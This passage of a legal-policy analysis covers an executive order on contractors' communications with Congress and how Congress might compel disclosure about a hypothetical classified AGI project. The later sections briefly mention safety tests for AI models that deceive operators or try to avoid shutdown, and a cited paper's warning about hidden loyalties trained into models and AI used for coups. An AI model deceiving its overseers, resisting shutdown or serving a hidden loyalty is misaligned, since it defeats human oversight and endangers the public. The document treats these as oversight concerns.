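4. If a company does not comply, agencies must consider cancelling its contracts, or suspending or debarring it, which would keep it from winning new ones.

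Higham (2026) points out in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* that the penalties are not automatic. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies for the president, must write guidance on how to apply the order. In *A Rock and a Hard Place*, the law firm Sidley lists questions contractors still need answered, including which communications are privileged and how quickly the government must respond to a notice. Without a deadline for that response, a committee could give a company two weeks to produce documents while the White House takes two months to review them. The company would then miss the committee's deadline even if the White House eventually objected to nothing.

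The administration had tried less sweeping methods before. Co-Equal, a group that helps Congress with oversight, reports that the first Trump administration used nondisclosure agreements to stop private companies from informing Congress. Co-Equal also reports lawsuits to stop third parties from obeying subpoenas.

### The argument over the order

The administration's case is strongest for requiring contractors to notify the White House before they respond to Congress. Only the president can claim executive privilege, and a company that hands over a privileged document may destroy its confidentiality before the president knows that anyone has requested it. In the order, Trump maintains that officials must be able to work closely with contractors on sensitive matters without fearing disclosure to "unauthorized third parties". The order also presents coordination as a way to avoid wasting public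 funds on separate legal strategies and lawsuits over the same request, according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026).

Jessica Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government contracts law, argued in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* that the order makes contractors either endanger their whole business now or face contempt proceedings later. Ahdout (2026), in *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order*, also warned that the order may force contractors to risk contempt.

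The critics are right about the second requirement. The order lets the White House or an agency determine that a communication is privileged, but in Navarro's case the D.C. Circuit held that only a president, or someone the president has authorised, can claim the privilege. A contracting officer's email saying a document is privileged would probably not excuse a company that withheld it. President Reagan's 1982 rules, which required the president to approve every claim, would have avoided this problem.

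Trump also asserts in the order that Congress may seek information from contractors only for a valid legislative purpose that does not intrude on core executive functions. The requirement of a valid legislative purpose is settled law. The ban on intruding on core executive functions would let the administration object to almost any inquiry into a weapon or an intelligence programme. The Supreme Court imposed no such limit when it upheld the Teapot Dome inquiry into the attorney general's conduct.

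The order may also be weak as contracting law. An executive order directs government employees, and reaches private companies mainly through the government's power as a customer. Trump cited a 1949 law on federal property, which lets presidents set contracting policies that promote economy and efficiency. Judges have read that law broadly, but within limits. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit let President Carter require contractors to follow his guidelines on wages and prices. In 1996 it struck down President Clinton's order against contractors who permanently replaced striking workers, because the order conflicted with federal labour law. A company could use the 1996 decision to argue that a contracting policy cannot require it to commit contempt of Congress, which is a crime. A duty only to notify the White House would be much easier to defend.

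### A subpoena and a contrary instruction

Suppose that in February 2027 the Senate Armed Services Committee subpoenas the manufacturer of a faulty missile-warning satellite. The committee wants the company's invoices, its classified test report, and the chief executive's notes from a meeting with the president. The company notifies the White House, which tells it to send nothing.

No plausible privilege covers the invoices as a whole, although some details on them might be secret. The notes could be privileged under the August opinion if the president had asked the chief executive for advice, but probably not if the chief executive went to the White House to ask for a larger contract. The test report has nothing to do with advice to the president, so the president could withhold it only by claiming that it contains a national security secret.

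The company has several duties to consider, and they come from different places:

| Duty | Where it comes from | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a valid subpoena | Congress's power to investigate, and the contempt statute | A lawsuit, or prosecution if the Justice Department agrees |
| Report the request and follow instructions to withhold | Executive Order 14438 | Loss of contracts, suspension or debarment |
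| Keep classified papers from people without authorised access | The company's security agreement with the government | Loss of its clearance for secret work |
| Protect particularly sensitive kinds of information | Criminal secrecy laws | Prosecution |

The company normally cannot ask a judge to settle the conflict in advance because, according to Wright and Ganapathy, the Speech or Debate Clause generally bars a private witness from suing a committee over a subpoena. To get a ruling, the witness has to refuse to comply, then raise the privilege as a defence if the committee sues or prosecutors bring charges. A witness who wrongly refuses cannot use good faith as a defence to criminal contempt.

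The company's safest course would be to report the request at once and ask the White House for the president's own written claim for each document. The company could then give the committee everything the claims do not cover and a list of what it is withholding. Navarro lost partly because he had ignored his whole subpoena. If the dispute over the test report continued, the company could ask the Justice Department to sue, as the department did in 1976. A judge would then decide, and the company could obey the court's order instead of choosing between Congress and the president.

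The White House might refuse to make a formal claim and just repeat its instruction. The company would then have a financial reason to side with the president. Under the general federal sentencing law, the fine for a company convicted of contempt is normally at most $200,000, while a large defence contract can be worth billions. The government can also end most contracts for its own convenience, without proving that the company did anything wrong. Barring a company from future contracts, known as debarment, is harder. Federal rules require a proper cause and a chance to respond, and officials may use debarment only to protect the government, not to punish the company.

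But executives who defy the subpoena could also be jailed for contempt. The current Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute them for obeying the White House. If they refused in March 2027, however, a later administration could bring charges until March 2032, more than three years after Trump's term ends. A pardon, or the defence that they had followed official instructions, might protect them, but they couldn't be sure of either when deciding whether to comply.

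### Security agreements and secrecy laws

Even without the order, a contractor that handles secrets would have difficulty giving the test report to Congress. To get a clearance for its buildings and staff, it signs a security agreement promising to follow the government's rules on classified material. So it cannot just email the report to a Senate office, even if executive privilege doesn't apply. The committee would have to arrange a secure room and cleared staff, and would probably need the agency's help to move the document.

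These agreements do not clearly bar a company from answering Congress. The standard nondisclosure form that cleared employees sign has a clause preserving their existing rights and obligations concerning communications to Congress. Congress insisted on similar protection in the spending law at issue in the *Garfinkel* case.

Only some of the criminal laws against disclosing secrets make an exception for Congress. The statute that protects codes and intercepted communications allows people to give such information to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand". The law that protects the identities of covert agents has an exception for disclosures to the two intelligence committees. The main provisions of the Espionage Act have no such exception. They make it a crime to willfully give national defence information to someone "not entitled to receive it", and the two branches disagree about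 whether a member of Congress becomes entitled by asking or only when the executive branch approves. A prosecution for delivering papers to a committee under subpoena, in a secure room, would be extraordinary and would probably fail, but a company's lawyers would still hesitate to rely on that.

The government could do more damage by suspending the company's clearance, since courts give officials wide discretion over who may handle secrets. For a company whose work is nearly all classified, losing the clearance would be about as bad as debarment. The November order therefore adds less pressure on intelligence and weapons contractors, which already depended on the government's approval, than on companies that repair buildings or supply ordinary software.

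### How companies have responded

Companies have said little in public. SpaceX, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and Apple did not answer requests for comment after the August opinion, according to Semafor's *Tech companies mum on Trump executive privilege memo* (2026). Political Wire's *Corporations Weigh Executive Privilege Defense* (2026) quotes a December 5 Washington Post report that corporations with ties to Trump were considering using executive privilege to shield some of their contacts with the administration.

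The companies would need Trump to claim the privilege for them. He might hesitate to claim it over an embarrassing conversation if doing so confirmed that he had been seeking the company's advice. The companies could still gain time by asking the White House to review their documents. Wright and Ganapathy expect committee staff to move from voluntary requests to subpoenas if the reviews take a long time.

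Higham expects that legal challenges would be possible if the White House used the order to stop companies from obeying subpoenas. A contractor could sue over a cancelled contract, but most would rather stay on good terms with their largest customer. A Senate committee may be better placed to get a ruling. It could subpoena a contractor for a narrow set of factual documents and sue under the 1978 statute if the company refused. The company's lawyers would then have to show the judge that the president had actually claimed privilege.

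## Could Congress compel disclosure about a classified AGI project?

A classified AGI project would be a secret government programme to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Congress could probably find out that such a project existed and what it cost, and would have a good legal claim to its safety test results and incident reports. It would almost certainly not get a copy of the AI, and would struggle to get the advice the president had received. If the president supported a refusal to hand over documents, even those Congress had a right to might arrive too late to be useful.

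### What the administration has disclosed

No classified AGI project is publicly known. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from" (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*). If he is right, the government would need a private partner for such a project. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports, based on records The Intercept sued to obtain, that the military already works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

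The lack of public evidence of a classified AGI project does not prove much. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump allowed agencies to "develop AI technologies internally" when commercial products would not suit a mission. He also ordered a plan for high-security computing facilities and a classified annex within 90 days. The public text does not require a report to Congress. According to Singh's *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026), the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also has a classified annex.

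The administration has disclosed more about how it tests private companies' models. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, directs officials to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It also directs them to create a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

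The legal group Protect Democracy sued for the framework on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the framework had no legal basis and no oversight from Congress. The government released 132 pages, which revealed little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In early November, a White House office declined to produce the key documents despite an earlier agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

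Members of Congress made several requests of their own in the autumn of 2026:

- On September 14 Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, sought a classified briefing for all senators on the framework, technology exports to China and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. His announcement gave no date for one, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026).
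- On September 24 Todd Young, a Republican senator, asked for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers (Gold (2026), in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*).
- In early October two Democratic senators asked how far industry had influenced the framework (Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).
- On October 28 Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia requested a closed-door briefing by November 11 on the president's use of chatbots, including contracts, records and past incidents (Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

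No public record appears to show that the administration granted any of these requests, though it may have briefed some members in secret. None was a subpoena, so under the Justice Department's 1989 advice, officials could refuse them without claiming privilege. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers in January.

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Congressional committees can summon Clayton, who heads an office that Congress created. But the law requires him to keep the intelligence committees informed only about intelligence activities, and he could argue that advising the president on AI policy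 is not an intelligence activity.

The administration has also asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Government lawyers could later use that arrangement to argue that the centre's findings are confidential advice to the president.

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 created a Pentagon committee to prepare for advanced AI and AGI and requires it to report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Another section requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*.

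### A hypothetical subpoena

Suppose the Defense Department runs a classified AGI project with a private laboratory. The Senate Armed Services Committee learns of it in February 2027 and votes to subpoena the secretary of defense and the laboratory for five things.

| What the committee wants | Likely claim | Strongest answer | Best route | Realistic compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and budget | National security secret | Congress has to decide whether to pay for it, and a statute already requires notice | Refusing the next year's money | Total cost for all members, details for the committee's leaders |
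| Safety test results | National security secret | They are facts that members need in order to decide whether the work should continue | Subpoena to the laboratory, then a Senate lawsuit | Reading in a secure room, with instructions for attacks removed |
| Incident reports | National security secret, open investigation or internal debate | Officials should not use secrecy to hide failures or misconduct | Inspector general and employees, then a subpoena | A list of every incident and full reports on the worst |
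| Model weights | National security secret | Members must know that the model in use is the one that evaluators tested | Negotiation | Supervised testing without a copy |
| Advice to the president | Presidential communications privilege | The committee has a specific decision to make and no other source | Impeachment inquiry, or delaying a nomination | A list of decisions and a spoken summary of the reasons |

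The committee could easily show a legislative purpose, because it helps write the annual law that authorises the department's programmes. It might also be considering new rules for powerful AI. A mandatory licensing system would need a basis in statute, as the legal journal Just Security pointed out when discussing the June order.

### Existence and budget

Officials would probably begin by refusing to confirm that the project existed. Agencies often give the public that answer, but it is a poor one to give the committee that authorises the department's work. The law requires the Defense Department to report each year on its special access programmes to the armed services and appropriations committees, and to notify them 30 days before starting a new one. The secretary can leave sensitive details out of the report, but must then give them to the chair and senior minority member of each committee.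 A president who hid the whole project would therefore be disobeying a statute, which would put the refusal in Justice Jackson's weakest category of presidential power.

Officials could try to avoid the statute by describing the work as part of an existing programme. A large AI project is hard to conceal completely because it needs huge amounts of electricity and many specialised chips, but a private laboratory's ordinary business could account for both.

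Congress has also sometimes agreed not to ask about secret projects. During the Second World War it paid for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, although most members did not know what the money was for. When Senator Harry Truman's investigators asked about one of the project's plants, in Washington state, in 1943, Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry. Stimson told a few congressional leaders about the project in 1944 because he needed their help to get more money. The episode supports the committee's claim that presidents can trust some members with the greatest secrets. It also shows that a handful of informed leaders can approve a programme without real scrutiny by Congress as a whole.

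The committee would probably win this part of the dispute. A rival would learn little about how the AI works from its total cost, and a chamber that does not get the figure can refuse to fund the department's budget request.

### Test results and incident reports

Safety tests measure what an AI model can do and whether its operators can control it. Evaluators might check whether it helps users build weapons, deceives its operators or tries to avoid being shut down. The department could fairly object that a full report would describe ways to get past the model's safeguards. That would justify removing those descriptions from the report, but not removing the finding that the safeguards had failed.

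The deliberative process privilege would protect officials' arguments about what to do next, but not the scores, the test conditions or the evaluators' factual findings. A committee deciding whether to fund a more powerful version could make a much stronger case for needing these than the Watergate committee could for Nixon's tapes.

A committee can write a narrow subpoena more easily if it knows which documents to name, and Trump's June memorandum can help it identify some. The memorandum requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each term. "Controllability", for instance, is the ability to monitor and correct a system. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to draw up standard testing methods. The committee could ask for those methods and for the project's test results on each of the four requirements.

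The laboratory may hold useful results that are not classified. AI has no equivalent of Restricted Data, the category for nuclear secrets, so officials would have to show that the government owned, produced or controlled the results before classifying them. The government would usually not control the results of tests that the laboratory ran on its own commercial models before the project began, and those results could show whether the project had inherited a known fault.

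Congress can learn things from incident reports that it would not learn from an average accuracy score, because a project can pass its planned tests and still go wrong in use. In their letter, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) describe an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

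The department might say that an investigation was still open, which would justify a short delay or removing witnesses' names. It would have a harder time defending a refusal to say how many incidents had occurred. The committee should ask for a numbered list of every incident before choosing which reports to read, so that officials could not offer only the least embarrassing ones. Cleared aides could then compare a random sample of edited reports with the originals, as the D.C. Circuit proposed for the FBI's wiretap memoranda.

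Trump's memorandum defines "AI incident response" to cover technical malfunctions and lost or leaked data, but the public text never uses the phrase again. The definition may be left over from a draft, or the classified annex may contain rules on incidents, and the committee could ask which is the case.

### The model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. If Congress subpoenaed the weights, it would therefore be demanding the secret product itself, rather than information about it such as a test report.

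The president's national security claim would be strongest for the model's weights, and the committee's need for them would be weak. Members cannot learn whether a model is safe by reading billions of numbers, and a copy in the Capitol would be an obvious target for foreign spies. If the department had trained the model on nuclear weapons designs, it could also argue that the weights contained Restricted Data. A judge would be very unlikely to order the department to deliver them.

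But the committee would still need a way to check the model. If the department chose which version to test and which results to report, members would have to trust its choices. Cleared experts working for the committee could instead run their own tests at the project's site, without being able to copy the weights.

The department could also give the committee a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the model's weights and changes if anyone alters them. The code would not reveal how the model worked, but the experts could use it later to check that the department was still running the version they had tested. This would be a more useful concession than a sealed hard drive in a Senate safe, although each update would need a new fingerprint and the experts would have to be sure that the computer calculating it reported it correctly.

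### Advice to the president

The presidential communications privilege would cover memoranda in which advisers urged the president to start, speed up or stop the project, even if the memoranda contained no technical secrets. The Justice Department would extend its claim of privilege to the laboratory's chief executive, relying on its August 2026 opinion on private advisers. The committee would usually fail to show that the advice was "demonstrably critical", because it can judge the project from the tests, the costs and the orders that officials carried out.

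The privilege may not cover the orders themselves. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ruled that it did not cover a presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had distributed widely within the government. That case concerned a public records request for an unclassified document, so it would not settle a dispute over a secret annex. But the committee could argue that an instruction thousands of officials must follow is closer to a law than to confidential advice.

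A committee considering impeachment could make a stronger case for seeing the advice the president received, because the main question might be what the president knew. Otherwise, members would probably have to accept a list of the president's decisions and a spoken account of the reasons for them.

An AGI could also become one of the president's advisers, which raises the new question of whether Congress may see the president's conversations with it. Raskin and Garcia's letter cites reports that Trump "spent hours" in December 2025 talking to Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, and asked how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president. They argue that such questions and answers belong to the government under the Presidential Records Act, which the Justice Department considers unconstitutional. Even if they are right, the act would determine only who owns and keeps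 the records, not whether Congress may read them during the president's term.

No court appears to have decided whether executive privilege covers a machine's advice. The usual argument for the privilege, that advisers need confidentiality to speak candidly, does not apply to a chatbot. But the president's questions can reveal what options he is considering. A judge might therefore protect the questions more than the answers, though an answer often makes it easy to guess the question.

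### If the president supports the refusal

Enforcement would be hardest if the president formally claimed privilege. The Justice Department would not prosecute the secretary, and the Senate could not sue under its 1978 statute. The department would contest any other suit and might argue that even a judge could not safely read the test results.

The committee would do better to pursue the laboratory, which it could sue under the 1978 statute. But the White House could use the November contractor order to tell the laboratory to withhold documents. The laboratory might welcome the instruction, since it would have its own reasons to keep competitors and investors from learning about failed tests.

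An AGI project could also weaken the power Congress gets from controlling government spending. The Pentagon has to pay for a missile that nobody else will buy, but a private laboratory can fund much of its AI research from investors and commercial sales. The government might contribute mainly classified data, protection from spies and secure sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order relied on existing appropriations and left the funding of some new tasks unclear. A secret project could also begin with existing appropriations, so refusing the next year's money might not stop it.

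Congress could respond by restricting what the laboratory needs from the government. A defence bill could bar the department from sharing classified data with the laboratory, or giving it access to military networks, until the committee received the test results. The president could veto the bill, but would then lose the rest of it. Senators could also delay confirming officials who would oversee the project.

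These methods would work best if members of the president's party joined in. Young's request suggests that some Republicans want closer attention to AI threats, but he asked for talks between the administration and the industry, not secret documents. Republican senators who were willing to demand the boat-strike videos by law might hesitate to slow a project they believed was keeping the country ahead of China.

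### If the project's leaders act alone

The committee's legal position would be much stronger if the project's director and the laboratory's chief executive had decided on their own to tell Congress nothing. Executive privilege belongs to the president, so they could not assert it themselves, and after the Navarro ruling they could not rely on a sincere belief that the president would want secrecy.

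They could still ask for time to get instructions, since a director who handed over a file without permission could lose access to classified information, as Richard Nuccio did. So the committee should write to the president and the secretary at once, ask whether the president claims privilege over each item, and set a date for the reply.

If the president ordered the director to cooperate, the director would have no legal excuse left. The secretary could replace the director or cancel the laboratory's contract. Prosecutors could also bring contempt charges without departing from the 1984 rule.

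If the president supported the director instead, the committee would face all the obstacles described above, but it would at least have made the president take responsibility for the refusal. If the president did not answer, the director would have to consider the risk of being prosecuted by a later administration.

Project leaders might also withhold information from the president. That would be easier with a technology that few people in the White House could evaluate. The CIA may have withheld information about its interrogation techniques from President Bush, though accounts conflict. A president in that position would have good reason to help the committee, because its investigators might ask questions that his own staff had missed.

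### Lawsuits and the pace of AI

The three modern lawsuits over House subpoenas to executive branch officials lasted from about 21 months to more than seven years. AI can change a lot in that time. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, AI could complete tasks eight times as long by the end of a 21-month lawsuit. Progress has sped up since then, so that figure is probably too low. If the doubling time were four months, the tasks would be about 38 times as long.

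The executive branch sets itself much shorter deadlines. Trump gave officials 60 days to design the testing framework, and participating companies give the government at most 30 days with a model before its first release to trusted partners. If a committee waited two years for a test report, the project would probably have replaced the tested model several times by then.

The delay would hurt Congress even if it won. Documents about removed prosecutors or a failed gun investigation kept most of their value because they described events that were over. An old safety test would still help members find out who had ignored a warning, but it would be weak evidence of whether the current model was safe to use.

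The committee should therefore bargain for continuing access as well as past documents. It could ask for new test results each month, and for notice before the project trained a much larger model or let the AI direct its own development. A judge enforcing a subpoena might be reluctant to order reports that do not yet exist, but an agreement or a statute could require them. If the committee sued, it could start with a few documents it needed before a scheduled decision, such as a vote on the defence bill. That deadline might persuade a judge to hurry, as the approaching trial did in the case over Nixon's tapes.

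### Secrecy about a system that few people understand

Reading the documents might not be enough for Congress to oversee the project. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that secrecy and AI together make it much harder for Congress, the courts and others to check whether officials are acting lawfully and sensibly. Secrecy already prevents outsiders from seeing how officials make national security decisions, and even an AI model's operators often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

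In the wiretap dispute, aides who had an unedited memorandum could see why the FBI wanted to listen to someone. But an aide could read every memorandum about an AGI project and still not know how the model would behave in a crisis. To find out, the committee would need people who could design tests and question the evaluators. Congress has few such people, and a briefing for eight leaders who cannot bring technical staff would be nearly useless for this purpose.

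Deeks has suggested that Congress borrow from the law on covert action, which requires a president to approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. A similar law for the riskiest military and intelligence uses of AI would help with Congress's most basic difficulty, which is that it cannot ask for documents about a project it has never heard of. But the new law could also have the same weaknesses as the covert action law, such as notices that go only to the Gang of Eight.

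A project that only a few people controlled could threaten Congress's own position. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone seizing power illegally has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work. The paper warns about AI that is loyal to a particular leader, developers who train hidden loyalties into a model, and leaders who keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

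Because these dangers are predictions and nobody has yet seized a government in this way, a judge would probably give them limited weight. They are still a good reason for Congress to want records of who can give the model orders, who can change its training, what it has been used for, and whether anyone has tested it for hidden loyalties. Congress might also have fewer informants in a project where AI did most of the work. It learned about the Guatemala killings and the Ukraine call from employees who objected to what they had seen.

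The opposing argument is that disclosure could help a rival government build the same system. Someone who stole the weights would get the finished model without paying for the research or training. Methods may be even harder to protect, because a valuable training technique can be short enough to remember after reading it. Trump's memorandum calls for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" and orders agencies to help companies guard against attempts to copy a model by training another on its answers. One leak could end a lead of only months. News that the project existed might also lead a rival to speed up its own work or try sabotage.

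This is a strong argument for withholding the weights and the details of training. It is much weaker for costs, incident reports or a list of who can command the model, because an engineer could not learn from these how to build one. It also supports secrecy from the public more than secrecy from a committee. A large project would already have shared its secrets with many employees of the department and the laboratory, so briefing a dozen members and aides in a secure room would add some risk, but probably not much. The briefing would also give the project critics whom neither its director nor the president could fire.

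### Would evaluators inside companies help Congress?

Some members of Congress want to place government evaluators inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do this and create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The government could block dangerous models and require limits on how fast their capabilities grew. Developers would be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed others.

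These provisions would give the executive branch much better information, but they would not give Congress its own right to that information. The evaluators would work for a department whose head serves the president. If a committee asked for their findings, the department could delay, argue that drafts were part of its internal debate, or ask the president to claim that the findings were a national security secret. The informal reporting to the White House that PBS News described shows how easily testing staff in Commerce could come under closer political control.

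Congress would still benefit, because the evaluators would write regular reports that a committee could request by date and title, and they could testify as experts not paid by the companies. A committee could compare their findings with the laboratory's own. Inspectors who found a serious danger might also tell Congress, though those working on classified models would need legal protection at least as strong as intelligence employees have.

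The act might not apply to the hypothetical project. Its rules for companies that develop AI would cover the laboratory's commercial models, but the Defense Department could argue that they did not cover a model it owned and ran on its own computers. Most of the measures would also not start until 18 months after the act became law. If that happened in March 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until September 2028, a few months before the end of Trump's term.

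A few additions to the act would improve Congress's access more than the evaluators alone would. The act could cover models that the government builds or commissions, and require the evaluators to send their findings to named committees and the department at the same time. It could let the committees' own cleared experts repeat the tests, and give both chambers an express right to sue for missing reports. To avoid the problem with the intelligence laws, it could not include an exception for "exceptionally sensitive matters", since officials would probably put an AGI project in that category first. A president could still claim a constitutional right to withhold a finding, but he would be defying a specific statute.
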